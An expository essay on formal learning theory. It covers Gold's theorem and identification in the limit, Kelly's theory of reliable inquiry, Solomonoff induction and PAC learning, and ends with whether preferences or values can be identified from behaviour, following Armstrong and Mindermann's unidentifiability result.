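# Learning in the limit and whether AI can learn human values

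## Putnam, Gold and the limits of learning from examples, 1965 to 1980

Formal learning theory is the mathematical study of which questions a learner can eventually answer correctly from an endless stream of data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold developed it out of mathematical logic in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly later built a general theory of scientific inquiry on it. Linguists and psychologists have argued for decades over what its best-known theorem implies about children. More recently, the theorem has come up in arguments about whether an AI system could learn human values.

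A hypothesis that fits every observation so far may be true, or the next observation may refute it, and nobody can tell which from the data already collected. If learning required certainty, nobody could learn a general law from examples. Putnam and Gold set a weaker standard, under which a learner must reach the right answer after finitely many mistakes and then keep it, but need never know that it has done so.

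### Computations that may revise their answers

In ordinary computability theory, a yes-or-no question is decidable if some program, given any case of it, eventually stops with the correct answer. *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (Putnam, 1965) relaxed this definition. It lets the program change its answer any finite number of times, as long as the last answer is correct, and doesn't require a way to tell whether the last answer has arrived. Someone who always trusts the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and then be right, without ever being sure of it. An earlier report version of the paper (Putnam, 1961) called this "Humean induction", after David Hume, who argued that no run of past cases can prove a general rule.

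The formal definition uses a computable function f(x, y), where x is the case in question and y can be read as time. A property P is a trial-and-error predicate if, as y grows, f(x, y) settles permanently on 1 whenever x has P, and permanently on 0 whenever x lacks it. For example, no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But a trial-and-error procedure can settle on the right answer by starting with "no", running the program, and switching to "yes" if it stops. The procedure changes its answer at most once, but however long the answer has stayed at "no", that doesn't prove the program will run forever.

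Putnam showed that the trial-and-error predicates are exactly those a program could decide if it could also look up the answer to any instance of the halting problem. If the program may change its answer at most k times on any input, for some fixed k, it can decide only the predicates that can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from questions like the halting problem. Even with no limit on revisions, the method cannot settle some questions, such as whether a given program halts on every possible input.

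Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965), printed directly before Putnam's paper in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, gave nearly the same definition. An algorithm produces an endless sequence of guesses, and it solves the problem "in the limit" if from some finite point on all the guesses are correct and the same. Putnam's program has its whole input from the start and lacks only running time. Gold also applied the idea to a harder situation, in which the learner receives the evidence piece by piece, as a scientist or a child does. He did this in a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum, which became the 1967 paper "Language Identification in the Limit".

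### Gold's model

In this theory, a language is any set of strings. The strings may be grammatical English sentences, or numbers, true statements or permitted actions written in some code. The hypothesis class is the set of languages that contains the target, which is the language the learner must identify. The learner is any rule that takes the finite data seen so far and returns a guess from the class.

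Gold considered two main kinds of data. A "text" contains only positive data: it eventually includes every string in the target language and no others, in any order and with repeats allowed. An "informant" provides labelled data, eventually including every possible string, each marked as inside or outside the language. A learner identifies a language in the limit if, on every such stream for that language, it settles permanently on the right answer after finitely many guesses. It identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class.

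Shafer's (2021) Berkeley lecture notes, *Language Identification in the Limit*, illustrate the model with a guessing game. A teacher has a set of numbers in mind and reveals 6, and the learner guesses the set {6}. After the teacher reveals 18, the learner changes the guess to the multiples of 6, which also fits the next number, 60. Then the teacher reveals 14, and the learner changes the guess to the multiples of 2, which also fits the next number, 1002. The teacher never confirms a guess, so the learner can't tell whether this one is right or whether a later odd number will rule it out.

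This definition sets no deadline, and even the simplest classes show that it could not set one. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) is about the easier task of producing new correct strings without identifying the language, but it gives an example of a class with only two languages, one containing all strings and the other all strings of even length. A learner can identify either language by guessing "even length" until a string of odd length appears, then switching to "all strings". But no number of examples fixed in advance is enough, because the stream could show that many even-length strings before the first odd one.

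### The theorem and its proof

Gold's theorem, proved in 1967, is that no learner can identify a superfinite class of languages in the limit from positive data. A superfinite class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Gold's proof had some technical complications because he was classifying computable learners. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the simpler and more general core of the argument, which constructs, for any given learner, a data stream on which that learner fails.

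Suppose a class contains every finite set of positive integers, together with the set N of all positive integers, and some learner identifies every finite set in the class. An imaginary adversary chooses the learner's data. It first shows the number 1 repeatedly. Continued forever, this would be complete positive data for the set {1}, so the learner must at some point guess {1}. The adversary then shows 2 repeatedly. If only 2s followed forever, the whole stream would be complete positive data for {1, 2}, so the learner must at some point guess {1, 2}. The adversary then moves on to 3, and so on without end.

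Each number appears after a finite wait, so the full stream contains every positive integer and nothing else. This makes it valid positive data for N. But on this stream the learner guesses {1}, later {1, 2}, later {1, 2, 3}, and returns to a wrong finite guess infinitely often, so it never settles on N. Therefore no learner can identify both N and every finite set. The same construction works with any other infinite language in place of N.

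The proof assumes only that the learner assigns some guess to each finite stretch of data. It applies even to an uncomputable learner with unlimited memory and the solution to the halting problem built in, so more computing power does not avoid the result. Johnson points out that the adversary is a metaphor, because the proof only has to establish that a stream exists on which the learner fails.

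The argument also works without finite sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a version in which every language is infinite. Their class consists of all arithmetic progressions of integers, both those with a first member and those that run forever in both directions. The adversary starts near zero and counts upwards until the learner guesses "all integers from −1 up". It then adds −2 and counts upwards again until the learner guesses "all integers from −2 up". By repeating this forever, the adversary shows every integer, while the learner guesses too small a set infinitely often.

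The learner fails in both versions because one hypothesis lies inside another. If it guesses a set that is too small, some later item will reveal the mistake, but if the set is too large, every item it sees will fit the guess, so positive data can never correct it.

### Labelled data and the source of the stream

Labelled data remove this asymmetry. Suppose the hypothesis class is countable, so its members can be listed as H1, H2, H3 and so on. The learner always guesses the first hypothesis on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. The target is on the list, and only finitely many hypotheses come before its first appearance. Each of those differs from the target on at least one string, and is eliminated by the time that string arrives with its label. After the last of these eliminations, the learner guesses the target, and no later label can contradict it. With only positive examples,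 the same rule fails whenever a hypothesis that strictly contains the target comes earlier on the list.

So every countable class, including the superfinite class above, is identifiable from labelled data. Uncountable classes are not identifiable from either kind of data, because there are only countably many finite stretches of data and the learner can make only one guess on each. Even for a countable class, the learner who runs down the list may have to be uncomputable. Gold's learners were computable. Johnson reports that, from labelled data, such learners can identify the class of primitive recursive languages, roughly those whose membership test is a program with loops of a length known beforehand, but not the class of all decidable languages, which are those with any computable membership test.

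Gold found one more way around the impossibility, which Johnson's appendix lists as an "anomaly". The learner still sees only positive examples, but a primitive recursive function must generate them, and the learner may answer with a program that lists the members of the language instead of one that tests for membership. A single learner then identifies every language that any program can list. It goes through all primitive recursive functions in order and picks the first whose output matches the data so far. Because the learner is guessing the function that generates the examples, the data will eventually contradict any wrong guess, as happens with labelled data. The right function, once found, is itself a program that lists the language.

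This exception is narrow, because computable learners fail on superfinite classes again if the stream may come from any computable function, or if they must answer with a membership test. An uncomputable learner with a complete list of the computable streams could use the same method on all of them, since there are only countably many. Gold's theorem applies to uncomputable learners only because positive data may arrive in an order that no program could produce. What we can conclude from the theorem about a particular learner in the world therefore depends a good deal on what generates its data.

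### Angluin's condition

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed exactly which countable classes of languages a learner can identify from arbitrary positive data. A class qualifies if and only if every language L in it has a tell-tale set, a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without the risk that the true language is a smaller one inside L.

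Shafer proves both directions. To see that the condition is sufficient, suppose the learner always guesses the first language on the list that contains all the data so far and whose tell-tale set has appeared in full. The learner never guesses a wrong language listed before the target if that language's tell-tale set never appears in full. If the set does appear, then the target contains it and so cannot be a proper subset of the wrong language. The target must therefore have a member outside the wrong language, and when that member eventually appears in the data, the learner rules the wrong language out.

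The converse rests on a lemma that Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum published in 1975. If a learner identifies L, there is some finite sequence of members of L after which no further members of L will change its guess. Otherwise an adversary could present all of L in an order that made the learner change its guess forever. The items in this "locking sequence" form a tell-tale set. If a strictly smaller language in the class contained them all, a stream for that language could begin with the locking sequence, and the learner would keep guessing L. A computable learner also needs a program that can list a tell-tale set for each language in the class.

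In the superfinite example N has no tell-tale set, since any finite set of numbers is itself a smaller member of the class. Tell-tale sets do exist in the class whose languages are the multiples of i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This class is also infinite, all its languages are infinite, and many are nested, as the multiples of 12 are within the multiples of 6, and those within the multiples of 2. But the single number i is a tell-tale set for the multiples of i, because any language in the class that contains i also contains all its multiples, and so cannot be strictly smaller. A learner that guesses "the multiples of the smallest number seen so far" is right as soon as i appears, and stays right. Before then, its guesses can contradict the data. Shown 6, 18, 60 and 14, it still guesses the multiples of 6, although 14 is not one of them. Identification in the limit does not penalise such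 guesses.

Adding one hypothesis to a learnable class can make the class unlearnable. For example, a learner can identify the class of sets that each contain every positive integer except one by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest it has not yet seen. If N, the set of all positive integers, is added, no learner can identify the enlarged class. Any finite set of positive integers is contained in some set that omits only one number, so N has no tell-tale set. This class has no growing chain of languages like the one the adversary used in Gold's proof. Angluin's condition covers failures caused by such chains as well as failures like this one.

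### The dispute over innate grammar

Gold's model had an obvious application to how children learn language. Children hear a great many correct sentences, but adults seldom tell them which strings of words are not sentences, and children tend to ignore such corrections when they get them. They therefore seem to learn from positive examples alone. Many linguists and psychologists concluded that children must be born with knowledge that narrows down the possible grammars. Clark and Lappin (2011) quote Kenneth Wexler, who in 1999 ranked learnability theory among the strongest arguments for innateness because, he argued, no possible mechanism could learn human grammar without serious constraints on it. They reply that Gold's results do not entail this.

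Johnson reconstructs the argument as follows. If nothing constrains the languages that a child can consider, natural languages are unlearnable unless the child has negative data. Children have no negative data, yet they learn natural languages. So there are constraints, and these must be innate.

Johnson does not accept this argument either, but first answers several well-known objections that misread the theorem. Learnability in Gold's sense is a property of classes of languages, not of single languages. A learner that always guesses English learns English, so the theorem does not show, as some critics had thought, that languages with complicated structure, such as relative clauses, are unlearnable. The size of the class does not matter in itself either. If a class contains infinitely many languages and no two share a sentence, one sentence is enough to identify the target. The theorem also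 covers learners with biases, though other critics objected that Gold's learner was unrealistically free of them. A real child, they argued, might prefer simple hypotheses or treat the absence of an expected sentence as a hint that it is ungrammatical. Such biases can affect which languages in a superfinite class the learner gets right, but no bias lets it get them all right.

Johnson's own objection is that "learnable" changes its meaning halfway through the argument. In Gold's sense, a class is learnable if some learner, possibly nothing like a child, converges exactly on every possible stream, with no time limit. In the everyday sense, a language is learnable if nearly every normal child in a nearly normal environment picks up something close enough to it by about the age of five. Johnson cites an estimate that this takes around 4.3 million sentences. Neither property implies the other.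 Natural languages are learnable in the everyday sense, but Gold's theorem doesn't support the premise about constraints if "learnable" has that meaning. The theorem does support that premise in Gold's sense, but nobody has shown that natural languages are learnable in that way, because no child has to cope with every conceivable stream. Johnson compares the situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what any calculator can do but has not been a practical problem for calculator manufacturers. Gold's model also doesn't represent innateness, so even if the argument did establish constraints, their origin would be a separate question.

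This seems right. It doesn't change the mathematics, but it blocks the inference from "no learner succeeds on every stream" to "no learner without inborn grammar succeeds on the streams that children get".

Chater and Vitányi, in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* (2007), prove a positive result for that second situation. They assume that the stream of speech comes from a computer program fed with random coin flips, which allows almost any mixture of rule and chance. Their learner looks for, roughly, the shortest program that would reproduce everything heard so far, and uses it to predict what comes next. They also change the standard of success, so that the learner must predict speech, judge sentences and speak in a way that comes ever closer to the community around it, but need not name the exact language. Building on a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978, they prove that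 the learner meets this standard. As the data grow, the probability it gives to a continuation approaches the true probability, with a probability that itself tends to 1.

The random source lets missing sentences count as evidence. Suppose a child has heard "went" countless times and never "goed". Gold's definition requires the learner to succeed even on a stream where "goed" is correct but first appears after a billion instances of "went". If sentences appear with stable probabilities, such a stream is extremely unlikely, so going a long time without hearing "goed" is good evidence that it is incorrect. This does not contradict Johnson's point about indirect evidence, because missing sentences still don't help a learner that must succeed on every stream, however unlikely.

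Chater and Vitányi's ideal learner has to calculate quantities that no computer can calculate, and they leave open how well a computable approximation would do. Their theorems also assume as much data as the learner may need, so they do not settle whether a child could learn a language from a few million sentences.

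## Kelly, Genin and Sterkenburg: from reliable inquiry to machine learning, 1996 to 2026

Gold's learner guesses a language, but his model fits any question about an endless stream of data, such as whether all ravens are black when ravens are observed one at a time. In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), the philosopher Kevin Kelly built a general theory of inquiry on this model. He replaced Gold's class of languages with any set of competing hypotheses about the stream, and graded each question by the strongest kind of success that some method can guarantee. Some questions can be settled by proof, others can only be answered by a method that is eventually right, and for some no method can guarantee even eventually being right.

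### Grades of success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite number of observations will prove it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite number will disprove it. A hypothesis that is both is decidable. Suppose an ornithologist examines ravens one by one forever, and each is black or white. "The first raven is black" is decidable. "Some raven is white" is verifiable, since one white raven proves it, but not refutable, since no finite run of black ravens rules out a white one later. Its negation, "all ravens are black", is refutable but not verifiable.

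The weaker grades do not require proof. A method verifies a hypothesis in the limit if it settles permanently on "yes" exactly when the hypothesis is true. It refutes a hypothesis in the limit if it settles permanently on "no" exactly when the hypothesis is false. A method that does both decides the hypothesis in the limit. "All ravens are black" is decidable in the limit, because a method can answer "yes" until a white raven appears and "no" from then on. Putnam's trial-and-error procedure for the halting problem works the same way.

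"Only finitely many ravens are white" is harder, because no finite set of observations proves or disproves it. A method can still verify it in the limit by answering "no" after each white raven and "yes" after each black one. If the white ravens run out, the answer stays at "yes"; otherwise, the method keeps returning to "no".

But no method can decide this hypothesis in the limit. An adversary can show black ravens until the method answers "yes", which it must eventually do because the hypothesis would be true if only black ravens followed. The adversary then shows white ravens until the method answers "no", which it must also eventually do, and then goes back to black ones and repeats the cycle, so the method keeps changing its answer forever.

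Background knowledge can raise the grade. Suppose the ornithologist knows that one colour is the exception, so either only finitely many ravens are white or only finitely many are black. This rules out the adversary's stream, which contains infinitely many ravens of each colour. Both hypotheses still fit any finite data, but a method can now decide between them in the limit. It keeps its current answer until the colour it names as the exception makes up more than 70% of the ravens seen so far. The true exceptions eventually run out, and the share of the other colour then climbs towards 100%.

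Some questions can't be settled even with all the data. The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that certain theories of how the mind divides into modules predict the same responses to every stimulus, in both healthy and brain-damaged people. No method can correctly choose between these theories, even in the limit. Jeffrey Bub replied that a correct choice becomes possible under restrictive assumptions about how modules connect. The same problem arises in learning human preferences when behaviour is the only evidence.

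### Verifiable hypotheses as open sets

Kelly's grades correspond to notions from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness and boundaries without measuring distances. Each hypothesis corresponds to the set of all endless sequences of observations on which it is true. A topology specifies which sets count as "open". Any union of open sets must be open, and so must any intersection of finitely many open sets.

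Verifiable hypotheses obey both rules. If any hypothesis in a collection of verifiable ones is true, some finite evidence will prove it, which also proves that the collection contains a true hypothesis. Evidence can also prove that all of them are true, but only if there are finitely many. "Raven 1 is black", "raven 2 is black" and so on are each verifiable, but nobody can finish checking them all. So the verifiable hypotheses are the open sets. The refutable ones are the closed sets, which are the complements of open sets, and the decidable ones are both open and closed. The sequence in which every raven is black lies on the boundary of "some raven is white", because every finite part of it could also be the start of a sequence with a white raven. Hume's problem of induction arises at such boundary points.

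Kelly's book proves that a learner can identify the true hypothesis in the limit, among countably many rivals, exactly when each rival is a countable union of refutable hypotheses. For example, "only finitely many ravens are white" is the union of "no raven is white", "at most one raven is white", "at most two" and so on, each of which is refutable. The condition is sufficient because a learner can list the refutable parts of all the rivals and always guess the rival that contains the first part not yet refuted. Gold's learner went down a list of whole hypotheses in the same way. The theorem also qualifies Karl Popper's view that scientific hypotheses must be falsifiable, because a learner can reach the truth about an unfalsifiable hypothesis if it divides into falsifiable parts.

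### Coins and other random data

All this assumes that observations can contradict hypotheses, but random data rarely do. For example, a million tails in a row are logically compatible with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Konstantin Genin, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Kelly, worked with him on extending the theory to random data.

*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly 2017) calls a statistical hypothesis verifiable if, for every bound on error, however small, some method meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is false, the chance of wrongly concluding that it is true stays below the bound at every sample size. If it is true, the chance of concluding so tends to 1 as the sample grows. Genin and Kelly prove that, under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are again exactly the open sets of a topology, in which two probability distributions are close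 if they give nearly the same probabilities to observable events. Two coins are close in this sense if their chances of heads are close. "The coin is exactly fair" is refutable but not verifiable. At any sample size, a coin with a small enough bias produces nearly the same results as a fair one, so a method likely to recognise a fair coin is also likely to call the slightly biased one fair.

In *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026) extend these results and grade several questions about a coin. In the table, p is the chance of heads.

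| The two hypotheses | The best that a test can do |
|---|---|
| p is below 0.4, or above 0.6 | A number of flips fixed in advance is enough |
| p is below 0.5, or above 0.5 | The chance of a wrong verdict has a bound on both sides, but the test may suspend judgement for as long as it needs |
| p is at most 0.5, or above 0.5 | Only the chance of wrongly concluding "above 0.5" has a bound |
| p is a rational number, or a rational number plus √2 | The test is right in the limit, with no bound on either error |
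| p is rational, or irrational | No test is right in the limit for every p |

In the first row, a test that goes with the majority has at least a 99% chance of being correct after 231 flips, by Hoeffding's inequality. In the second row, no fixed number of flips is enough, because p could be arbitrarily close to 0.5. "Right in the limit" means that the chance of error tends to zero. Boeken and colleagues show that whenever such a test exists, there is also one that, with probability 1, makes only finitely many mistakes, which is the statistical counterpart of identification in the limit. This second test splits the data into blocks, runs the first test on each block and takes a majority vote.

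One ordinary question that falls into the lowest grade is whether two variables are conditionally independent. X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable, Z, if X carries no further information about Y once Z is known. Programs that infer causes from correlations rely heavily on tests of this. László Györfi and Harro Walk claimed in 2012 to have a test that was always right in the limit, but their proof contained an error. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no such test exists, even if all the distributions have continuous densities and the dependent ones have smooth densities. Suppose a test's rate of false alarms tends to at most 5% in each case of independence. Then for any figure above 5%, such as 5.1%, there is some case of dependence that the test detects, in the long run, no more often than that. The question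 becomes answerable if one assumes, for instance, that the distribution of X changes only gradually as Z changes.

### The missing deadline and Ockham's razor

Wesley Salmon and other philosophers objected that convergence in the limit is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. A method could output "a white raven exists" for the first million black ravens, then switch to a sensible rule, and still be right in the limit. If this is all that reliability requires, the theory offers no guidance to anyone who has to make a decision today.

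Learning theorists reply by adding a second goal, to reach the truth with as few changes of mind as possible. A method that guesses "all ravens are black" until it sees a white one changes its mind at most once. If a method instead guesses "some raven is white" after seeing only black ones, it must eventually switch if black ravens keep appearing, or it would never reach the truth in a world where all ravens are black. A white raven could then appear and force a second change.

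The argument generalises. Suppose the ornithologist knows that there are at most two white ravens and wants to know how many. "Exactly two" is verifiable, so it gets simplicity rank 0. If we set that hypothesis aside, "exactly one" becomes verifiable and gets rank 1, and "none" then gets rank 2. A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis, and the highest rank is the number of mind changes that even the best method may need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem that a method achieves this minimum only if every hypothesis it adopts is the uniquely simplest one that fits the data. This is a form of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler theories. A learner who starts with "exactly one" might have to switch to "none", back to "exactly one" and then to "exactly two", which is three changes instead of two.

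Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, dismissed the textbook defences of Ockham's razor as "wishful, circular, or irrelevant", since a bias towards simplicity seems to help only if the truth is simple. The new argument compares learners by their worst case across all possible worlds, including complex ones, so it doesn't assume that the truth is simple. By that measure, the learner who starts with the simpler hypothesis never does worse. The simplicity ranking doesn't depend on vocabulary, because it uses only what the data would prove. It does depend on which possibilities are open, so the same object can be simple in one problem and not in another.

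Oliver Schulte applied the idea to particle physics. There, the method that minimises mind changes selects the conservation laws that rule out as many unobserved reactions as possible. On the known data, it makes exactly the same predictions as the laws physicists use, such as the conservation of charge and baryon number.

Genin found a version for random data. The *Dissertation Abstract* of Genin's 2018 thesis calls a method α-progressive if its chance of giving the true answer never falls by more than α as the sample grows. For typical problems such methods exist for every α above zero, and all of them must follow a probabilistic form of Ockham's razor. To see why, suppose a method is likely to output "biased" after 100 flips of a fair coin. It must later become likely to output "fair". A coin with a tiny bias would produce almost the same data at both sample sizes, so for that coin the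 method would be likely to be right at first and wrong later. Genin calls this a "non-circular epistemic justification" of the razor.

The reply to Salmon partly succeeds. It rules out a learner who insists on white ravens for a million observations. But the theorems set no deadline, and staying silent adds no changes of mind, so a learner may say nothing for a million observations and then guess. The theorems also don't show that the simplest hypothesis is probably true at any given moment.

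### Putnam's diagonal argument and Solomonoff's predictor

Kelly's theorems allow methods that no computer could carry out. In 1963 Putnam had asked what a computable method could achieve. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam argued that a method based on such rules should be computable and should eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate. He proved that no method satisfies both conditions.

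Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. For any computable predictor that assigns probabilities to the next digit, 0 or 1, we can build a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns to expect the next digit. For example, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. If ties go to 0, the construction yields 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit more than an even chance. Another computable predictor can easily learn that sequence, but the same construction produces a different sequence that it can't learn.

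An uncomputable predictor can avoid the problem. It gives every computable probability distribution over sequences a positive starting weight and predicts with the weighted average. After each digit, it raises the weights of the distributions that predicted that digit best. If any of these distributions generates the data, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. On every sequence, the predictor does almost as well as each of the distributions. Under the usual logarithmic measure of loss, a distribution with a starting weight of 1/1024 can never beat it by more than 10 bits in total. The predictor is uncomputable because no program can list all and only the computable distributions.

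Ray Solomonoff proposed this mixture in 1964, along with other models that Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. They enlarged the class until it contained its own mixture. A program can list all the programs in the class if the class includes those that sometimes stall and produce no further output. These programs correspond to "semi-measures", in which the probabilities of the next digit may add up to less than 1. A computer can approximate the probability that a semi-measure gives to a whole finite sequence, using estimates that only rise towards the true value. The mixture of all the semi-measures has the same property, so it belongs to the class.

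Sterkenburg argued in a 2018 dissertation, and again in the 2026 chapter, that this escape fails. To predict the next digit, one divides the probability of the extended sequence by the probability of the sequence so far. The estimates of both keep rising, so their ratio can move up or down. A computer can therefore approximate the predictions only in the trial-and-error sense, with no sign of how close it has come. Anyone who needs a prediction must stop the approximation at some point. If a program chooses when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it, and if no program can choose, nobody can carry the procedure out. Enlarging the class again to include everything computable in the limit doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's argument works there too.

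Solomonoff's predictor also has a reputation for justifying Ockham's razor, because it gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. Sterkenburg is sceptical, since the same family of predictors can also be described mathematically without giving short programs a special role. The predictors are reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in the class. In machine learning, several researchers have used Solomonoff's theory to explain why neural networks generalise well. Chris Mingard and colleagues, for instance, found in 2025 that networks with random parameters tend to compute functions that compress well. Sterkenburg accepts that this bias may be important, but not that its resemblance to Solomonoff's predictor explains anything. Every computable method does well on some kinds of data and badly on others, so researchers still have to find out which kinds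 suit this bias.

This seems to me correct as a criticism of universal methods, but it doesn't affect Solomonoff's convergence theorems. Chater and Vitányi's positive result about language relies on an ideal learner of this kind.

### Learning with a sample size fixed in advance

Most theoretical work on machine learning uses a standard that does have a deadline. In PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, labelled examples come independently and at random from one unknown source. The learner must find a hypothesis that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability it makes few errors on new examples from the same source. The number of examples required must not depend on the true hypothesis or the source.

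Suppose a finite class contains 1,000 hypotheses, one of them true, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all n examples. A hypothesis that is wrong more than 10% of the time fits them all with a probability below 0.9^n. The chance that any such hypothesis in the class fits them all is therefore below 1,000 × 0.9^n, which is less than 1,000 × e^(−n/10). This bound falls below 1% when n reaches 116, so 116 examples give the learner at least a 99% chance of an error rate of 10% or less. With a million hypotheses, it would need 185.

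Identification in the limit is stricter than PAC learning in that the learner must eventually get the answer exactly right, but more lenient in that it sets no bound on the number of examples. For the class that contains only "all strings" and "all strings of even length", no fixed number of examples guarantees identification. A PAC learner needs only a few, because if odd-length strings are so rare that it has not seen one, wrongly guessing "even length" will cause few errors. A learner can also identify every finite set of whole numbers in the limit, but no sample size is enough to PAC learn that class. However many numbers the learner has seen labelled, the class allows every possible labelling of the rest.

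PAC learnability and identifiability in the limit do not imply each other. A learner can PAC-learn the class of rules "accept every score above r", where r is any real number, but it cannot identify r in the limit, because there are uncountably many candidates. PAC learnability depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. This dimension is 1 for the score rules and infinite for the finite sets, which can be identified in the limit but not PAC-learned. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) argues that whether a hypothesis is falsifiable in the short run depends on whether its VC dimension is finite, whereas falsifiability in the long run depends on topology.

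The PAC guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the training data. Even then, if no hypothesis in the class is true, it ensures only a result close to the best one available. The learner can't avoid this by using a class that contains every hypothesis. "No-free-lunch" theorems show that every learning algorithm does badly on some possible sources of data, so the designer has to assume something about the problem.

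### Value judgements in the design of algorithms

Some philosophers conclude from this that machine learning can never be free of values. Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that data alone never determine a conclusion, so designers need further principles, such as a preference for simplicity. Johnson also argued that nobody can cleanly separate scientific reasons for such principles from social and political ones. Ravit Dotan had drawn a similar conclusion in 2021 from a no-free-lunch theorem.

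Sterkenburg finds these arguments too quick in his December 2025 draft *Values in Machine Learning*. He distinguishes a general learning rule, such as "choose the hypothesis in the class with the fewest errors on the examples", from the particular class that a designer supplies. The PAC theorems support using the rule for reasons of accuracy, not politics. The choice of class can rest on beliefs about the subject matter. If nothing ultimately justifies those beliefs, as Hume argued, it doesn't follow that social values supply the missing justification, since they couldn't solve Hume's problem either.

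But Sterkenburg agrees that other considerations always enter in practice. Theorists assume that examples are random and independent partly because this makes the mathematics easier. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from the post office in Buffalo, New York. Their training method could not minimize a simple count of errors, so they used a smoother measure of error. They also had to judge whether the handwriting on Buffalo's mail was representative enough.

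The "values" in this debate are the reasons behind engineers' choices. The paper is not about machines that learn human values. Its conclusions are relevant to those machines only because they, like a program that sorts mail, would need assumptions that cannot come from their data.

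## Identifying human preferences from behaviour, 2018 to 2026

Learning theory cannot establish whether AI can learn human values until someone specifies which values are candidates, what data the learner receives and what counts as success. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use people's preferences as a stand-in.

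One possible specification treats a person's values as the set of actions the person considers permissible, with each action represented by a string. The learner observes someone who only does permissible things, and it succeeds if it identifies the set in the limit. Suppose there are infinitely many possible actions, and the candidates are all the moralities that forbid exactly one of them, plus the morality that forbids nothing. This class has the same structure as the sets that omit at most one number, so no learner can identify all its members from positive data. An action the learner has never seen may be forbidden or may just not have come up yet.

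Applying this theorem to people is an analogy. It assumes that real moralities form a class like the one in the theorem, that examples of behaviour can arrive in any order, and that nobody ever tells the learner what is forbidden. But people often object to what others do, which gives a learner negative examples.

Most technical work specifies the problem differently. The candidates are reward functions, which assign a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person wants it, and the data are the person's choices. Inferring the reward function from the choices is called inverse reinforcement learning. Reward functions can be unidentifiable, meaning that even an endless stream of choices would not distinguish between them. This is a worse obstacle than the one in Gold's problem, where different candidates always produce different complete data, so anyone who could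 see the whole endless stream would know the answer.

### Opposite preferences behind the same choices

Suppose Anna chooses tea over coffee every morning. She may like tea better and be good at getting what she likes, or she may like coffee better and always choose the option she likes less. The second explanation is absurd, but both predict the same choice every morning, and the same would be true of any other pair of drinks.

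Armstrong and Mindermann made this precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018. They describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which stands for all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation, so the person's policy is p(R). Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. This holds even if the observer already knows the entire policy, so further observation cannot show which pair is correct.

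Some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling all the rewards changes neither the person's choices nor their preferences. If a person's choices in one environment fit several reward functions, an observer can often tell which is right by watching the person in other environments, provided the person acts optimally. Once the observer allows for irrationality, any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might produce the observed policy whatever the reward. An assistant that knows nothing else about the reward cannot act safely on it. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall from the best result under some reward function is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

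Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Ockham's razor does not help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy it explains. Several absurd explanations are almost as simple as the policy. One is that the person wants nothing and happens to follow the policy. Another is that the person only ever wants to do exactly what the policy prescribes. A realistic explanation has to separate what the person wants from their forgetfulness, impatience and false beliefs. This takes extra information, so the realistic explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones. Its opposite, with −p and −R, is about the same length.

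This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. The symmetry between R and −R doesn't depend much on the choice of language, because any ordinary language can express "take the negative" in a few symbols.

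This kind of ambiguity would do little harm in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions, but either theory will do for making predictions. An assistant, however, also has to act on a person's preferences. If it accepts the perverse explanation of Anna's choices, it will correctly predict that she will choose tea, but it will bring her coffee because it believes she prefers it.

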